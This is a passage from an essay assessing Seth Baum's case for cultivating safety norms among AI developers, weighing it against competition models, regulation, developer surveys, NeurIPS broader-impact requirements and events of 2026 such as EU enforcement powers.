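Besides Cooter, Baum cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in 1996 that laws make statements, which can change what an action means to other people. For example, once the law requires owners to clean up after their dogs, a passer-by who objects to the mess no longer seems like a busybody. Sunstein also discusses the proposed ban on flag burning, which some people might support for what it expresses even if it led to more burning.

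In Cooter's account, the effect of a law's expression depends on what people expect others to do. Suppose that testing a system takes a team 10 units of effort, and that a team that skips it faces disapproval equivalent to 20 units multiplied by the share of teams that test. If 30% test, the disapproval is only 6 units, so more teams will skip testing. If 70% test, it is 14 units, so more teams will test. The tipping point is 50%. A law without a penalty could move the field from mostly skipping tests to mostly testing if it led teams to expect that most others would obey.

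If disapproval is weaker, worth only 8 units when everyone tests, it can never outweigh the cost of 10, and the law fails however many people believe in it. Adding a fine of 4 would solve the problem once three quarters of teams test, because disapproval would then be worth 6 and the two together would match the cost. Neither the norm nor the fine would be enough alone, which supports Baum's view that the two kinds of measure depend on each other.

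The calculation assumes that a fine leaves disapproval unchanged. Eric Posner's 2000 article on tax compliance, which Baum also cites, gives a reason to doubt this. Posner argues that people follow norms partly to signal that they would make reliable partners. A company that tests voluntarily shows its customers that it is careful, but when the law fines companies that do not test, testing may show only that the company fears the fine. *When Extrinsic Incentives Displace Intrinsic Motivation* treats crowding out as a practical problem for lawmakers, who already use rewards such as tax deductions for charity and rebates for recycling.

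Some evidence supports the expressive theory. Patricia Funk found in 2007 that turnout fell in Swiss cantons that abolished their fines for not voting, even though the fines had been only symbolic. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck found that after the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for same-sex marriage, Americans thought more of their fellow citizens supported such marriages, but their own opinions did not change. The ruling produced what Cooter calls expression without internalisation, at least in the short run. Appeals without a change in the law can fail. In a Minnesota experiment that Marsha Blumenthal and colleagues reported in 2001, letters telling taxpayers that most people pay honestly, or that taxes support valuable services, had little or no effect on what they declared.

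### From households to laboratories

Baum's advice to consider how people will react to a rule holds up best, because such reactions occurred in real institutions: a harmful one to the day-care fine and a helpful one to the Swiss voting fines. His advice to cultivate norms is also well supported, provided that one expects modest effects and praises those who already do well. Public commitments with reminders are worth trying with developers who already care about safety. These studies provide very little evidence about respected messengers or stigmatizing a technology, so those recommendations need other support.

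Persuading swimmers to take shorter showers is very different from persuading AI developers to build safer systems. A swimmer decides alone when to turn off the water, knows that using less is better, and gives up only a minute of comfort. A developer may disagree with her colleagues about which design is safer, and her manager may overrule her to release the product before a competitor does. A norm favoring safety can make her more willing to speak up, but it does not let her decide when the product is released.

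Averages also matter less in AI than in electricity. A power company's savings depend on total use, so it loses little if some households ignore the report. The harm from a dangerous AI system may depend on the least careful laboratory, and a norm that makes most laboratories somewhat more careful could leave that one unchanged. The heaviest electricity users responded most to the comparison with their neighbours, which is mildly encouraging. But many of them probably didn't know they used so much, whereas a laboratory that cuts its testing short to beat a rival does so knowingly.

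## How have later writers and events borne on the argument?

Few people have responded to Baum's paper directly. The most useful responses are a December 2016 review of AI risk charities and a passage in a 2018 survey of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence, but neither tests his claims.

The 2016 reviewer, who was advising donors, wrote that the paper "significantly informed my own thinking on the subject" and doubted that anyone in industry would have written it. The reviewer went further than Baum on regulation and thought that pushing directly for policy was a mistake, even though AI risk looks like a textbook case for regulation because developers impose a danger on everyone else. Governments consult experts before they write technical rules, so the reviewer expected no useful policy until leading researchers agreed. Campaigning for policy would also antagonise those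 researchers, and people who see safety law as an encumbrance are harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily. The reviewer could think of only one field where scientists were fairly content with punitive safety rules, nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised concerns were scientists.

Baum wanted regulators to design rules with developers' reactions in mind, whereas the reviewer wanted campaigners to wait until the experts agreed. The forecast now looks doubtful, because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024 while prominent researchers were still arguing in public about how dangerous AI is. The lack of consensus did not prevent the Act, though its usefulness can be disputed. The nuclear example better supports Baum's advice on respected messengers, because it suggests that scientists will accept strict rules when other scientists have asked for them.

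The 2018 survey mostly summarises Baum's case, including his advice to treat AI researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things and to assure them that a focus on safety does not threaten their jobs.

### Baum's own later work

Baum developed his argument further in 2018, when AI experts disagreed about whether to worry about existing systems or far more powerful future ones. He thought the more important division was between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for its effects on society. He wanted societalists who work on biased sentencing software and those who work on superintelligence to be on the same side.

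Baum expects societalist norms to last, and he also proposes that near-term concern can grow into long-term concern. People who care about society tend to reflect on ethics, which may lead them to consider future generations. He says many people who worry about long-term AI came to their concern this way.

That evidence is weak because it comes only from people who ended up worrying about the long term, looking back at how they got there. Learning how often people make this shift would require following researchers who began with near-term worries and counting how many came to worry about the long term. Baum's own discussion suggests that some would not shift. He observes that the principle of equality behind opposition to racial bias can also lead people to set racial bias aside, because future lives may vastly outnumber present ones. A researcher who has spent years on biased sentencing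 software might well reject an argument with that conclusion.

By 2021 Baum was paying more attention to companies. With Peter Cihon and Jonas Schuett, he surveyed how managers, workers and investors inside a corporation, and competitors, journalists and governments outside it, can steer its AI work towards the public interest. One of their cases is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's involvement, and that June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The case is unusually clear evidence that what developers want can change what a large AI company does. Baum, Cihon and Schuett conclude that people in these different positions achieve most when they work together, and they do not rank motives above rules.

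Google's employees had changed Google's conduct, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, reportedly including the data company Palantir.

### Willing developers in a race

The most serious objection to Baum's emphasis on motives is that competition can keep even willing developers from being careful. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, then at OpenAI, treat this as a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if everyone were careful, but each expects to do better by cutting corners.

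In this example with invented numbers, two laboratories each decide whether to develop a system carefully or rush it. The table gives the value of each outcome to one laboratory, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory is careful | 8 | 0 |
| Laboratory rushes | 9 | 4 |

Each laboratory does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 4, although both could have had 8 by being careful. Trust alone cannot solve this. If a laboratory thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 8*p* and rushing is worth 9*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* + 4. Rushing is therefore worth more even when the laboratory is certain that its rival will be careful (*p* = 1).

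Suppose the people who run the laboratory care about safety for its own sake, and value being careful at 2. Being careful is then worth 8*p* + 2, which exceeds 5*p* + 4 when *p* is above two thirds. A fine of 2 for rushing would have the same effect. With both the motive and the fine, being careful is the better choice if there is any chance that the rival will be careful too.

Baum can therefore reply that motives still matter under competition. They reduce the fine a regulator needs to impose, or how much rivals need to trust each other. But the people making the decision must have those motives. An engineer who cares about safety changes nothing if her managers don't care about it at all, unless she can make it hard for them to ignore her, as Google's employees did.

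Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely, which correspond to *p* and the four numbers in the table. Companies cooperate more readily when they trust each other, gain a lot if all are careful, lose little by being careful alone, gain little by exploiting a careful rival, and suffer badly if everyone rushes. The analysis assumes that coming first brings at least a moderate advantage, which is not always true, because late entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and build on its research.

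Askell and colleagues also give Baum some direct support. To examine a bad case, they mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, though they do not find this plausible. They warn that treating companies this way "can be self-fulfilling". Similarly, a company that sees its rivals losing confidence in it has less reason to trust them.

Askell and colleagues' comparisons with other industries favour rules, however. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make safety failures expensive. They also compare two self-regulation schemes. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects their plants and spreads good practice, and chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. The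 nuclear scheme has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

The chemical scheme may even have done harm. In 2013 Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised plants' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16% relative to similar plants whose owners had not joined. This is a warning more about voluntary commitments than about motives, because a company can join a scheme to improve its reputation without anyone in its plants caring more about pollution. But outsiders would find it hard to tell such a company from a sincere one, and so would an AI company's customers.

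### What developers do when someone asks them to be good

Studies of software and AI developers are more relevant here than research on swimmers or householders. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, affects developers' decisions. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about ethical problems at work, and told some of them to consider the code. The instruction had no observable effect on their decisions compared with those of a control group.

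The finding that a code of ethics did not change developers' answers implies that a professional society must do more than publish a safety norm to spread it. The finding is only limited evidence against Baum, since developers learn from a code what their profession approves of but not what their colleagues actually do, and considering a code once is unlikely to establish a norm. The decisions were also hypothetical. A code might have more effect when real users are at risk, but it might also be even less likely to work in practice, because a developer can change a questionnaire answer without consequence but may be penalized for delaying a product.

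A bigger test came in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, began requiring a statement of each paper's broader impact on society. Baum had long been interested in such requirements and had co-written a 2009 article on how the National Science Foundation's broader impacts criterion could help teach research ethics. The NeurIPS rule was lenient. The organisers said that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and that researchers submitting theoretical work could write that they foresaw no consequences for society. About 9% of submissions left the section out, according to the programme chairs.

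*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that researchers had mixed reactions. Few denied that AI raises ethical problems that somebody should address, but researchers disagreed about how to address them and how much responsibility falls on the individual researcher or the conference. This resembles the field that Baum and Amodei described in 2016. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory broader impact section with a checklist that asked, among other things, whether authors had discussed possible negative effects.

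The NeurIPS rule is hard to classify because it was a requirement, and so extrinsic in Baum's sense, but it came from the researchers' own community and had almost no penalty behind it. If it worked, it must have done so mainly by changing what researchers thought was normal. In *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020), the Montreal AI Ethics Institute hoped that other institutions would copy the rule for roughly this reason, to make considering societal impact more standard across the field. The institute also wanted researchers to speak publicly about the effects of AI to show the need for third-party regulation, so it treated norms as a route to rules as well as an alternative to them.

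The high rate of compliance is weak evidence about researchers' motives, because an author can write a paragraph about social impact on the night of the deadline, after making every decision that affects that impact. A better test would be whether researchers who expected to write the statement chose different projects or designs, but the reactions to the requirement don't show whether they did.

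### A survey of healthcare developers

In *Values tensions and values tradeoffs in the development of healthcare artificial intelligence*, Tovmasyan, Weinstein and Mittelstadt (2025) came closer to measuring what Baum cares about. They surveyed 185 healthcare AI developers about the values of fairness, transparency and profit. In one scenario, a customer finds that an algorithm works less well for part of the local population, such as an ethnic minority. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to warn other customers, to pause the software and investigate, and to design a marketing strategy around the product's strengths.

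Developers were more willing to act on a value when people at their workplace expected it and acted on it themselves, but the link was modest. The researchers asked two questions about workplace norms. On the one with the clearer result, a score 10 points higher out of 100 was associated with an intention about 1 point higher, after controlling for attitudes and other factors. Answers to both questions predicted intentions when the researchers also controlled for seniority, employment and years in the role.

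This fits Baum's case for norms, but the analysis pooled three values, one of which was profit, so the result concerns norms in general rather than safety norms in particular. A workplace that expects its staff to put revenue first may make them more willing to choose the marketing strategy. If so, a campaigner who wants to change norms in AI is competing with the norms that companies already have.

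Tovmasyan and colleagues also measured how far developers had internalised each value, which is about as close as a questionnaire gets to Baum's idea of wanting beneficial AI. Developers who had internalised a value more fully were somewhat more likely to intend to act on it. The researchers expected internalisation to matter most when a developer's values conflicted, but found no sign of this. This is discouraging for Baum because the competition objection is about such conflicts, where a developer wants both a fair product and a successful company.

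The survey's abstract and detailed results conflict on control. According to the abstract, low perceived control went with weaker intentions, which would fit the picture of willing developers whose employers hold them back. In the detailed results, developers who felt *more* able to act on a value had weaker intentions to do so on one of two questions, and there was no clear link on the other. Even the first of these results faded once the researchers allowed for seniority, employment and experience. The survey is therefore poor evidence that lack of control stops developers from acting on good intentions, but it hardly refutes the claim either, since a developer can fully intend to pause a product and then find that her manager will not let her.

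The researchers acknowledge that this gap between intention and action is the survey's main limitation. The participants were also young and fairly new to the work, averaging under 28 years old with a little over two years in a developer role, and some were not currently employed. A survey of this kind also can't establish whether the norm or the intention came first. Fair-minded developers may look for fair-minded employers, in which case the norm would accompany the intention without having caused it.

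### Three events of 2026

Recent events involve companies with far more at stake than the participants in these studies. Describing those events in Baum's terms requires interpretation, partly because outsiders can see what a company does but have to guess why.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The decision may support the competition objection, since a company that pauses alone is in the worst position in the table above, careful while its rival rushes, and even sincere managers may refuse to stay there. But managers who had come to care less about safety, or who had concluded that a pause by one company would protect nobody, could have made the same decision, so the episode does not show which motive was at work. It does show that a company can withdraw a self-imposed commitment that no law enforces.

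On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI development to speed up. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures, according to the Center's November newsletter.

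In Baum's terms, the statement is a social sanction, and it may also be an attempt at stigma. It resembles the hypocrisy experiments, but the signatories pointed out Anthropic's inconsistency in public, and people accused in public often defend themselves. The statement also fits poorly with Baum's advice to treat researchers as good people who sometimes do bad things, because it judges the company as a whole. The number of signatures measures how widely people disapprove. Establishing whether the disapproval changed anyone's motives would require knowing what Anthropic's staff and managers did differently afterwards, and whether they acted from conviction or to protect the company's reputation.

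The European Union now has a much stronger extrinsic measure. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of their global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers address the competition problem in a way that one company's good intentions cannot, because they also apply to its rivals in the European market. In the table, a credible penalty lowers the value of rushing for both laboratories.

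Four months is too short to judge how developers will respond to the Commission's powers, and the existence of those powers is not evidence that they work. Developers might come to regard the Commission's demands as part of competent engineering, or they might do the minimum and resent it. A company may also treat a fine as a price, as the Israeli parents apparently did. Losing access to the European market would be harder to treat that way, so the Commission may depend less on developers' goodwill when it can credibly threaten to restrict a model than when it can only fine the company.
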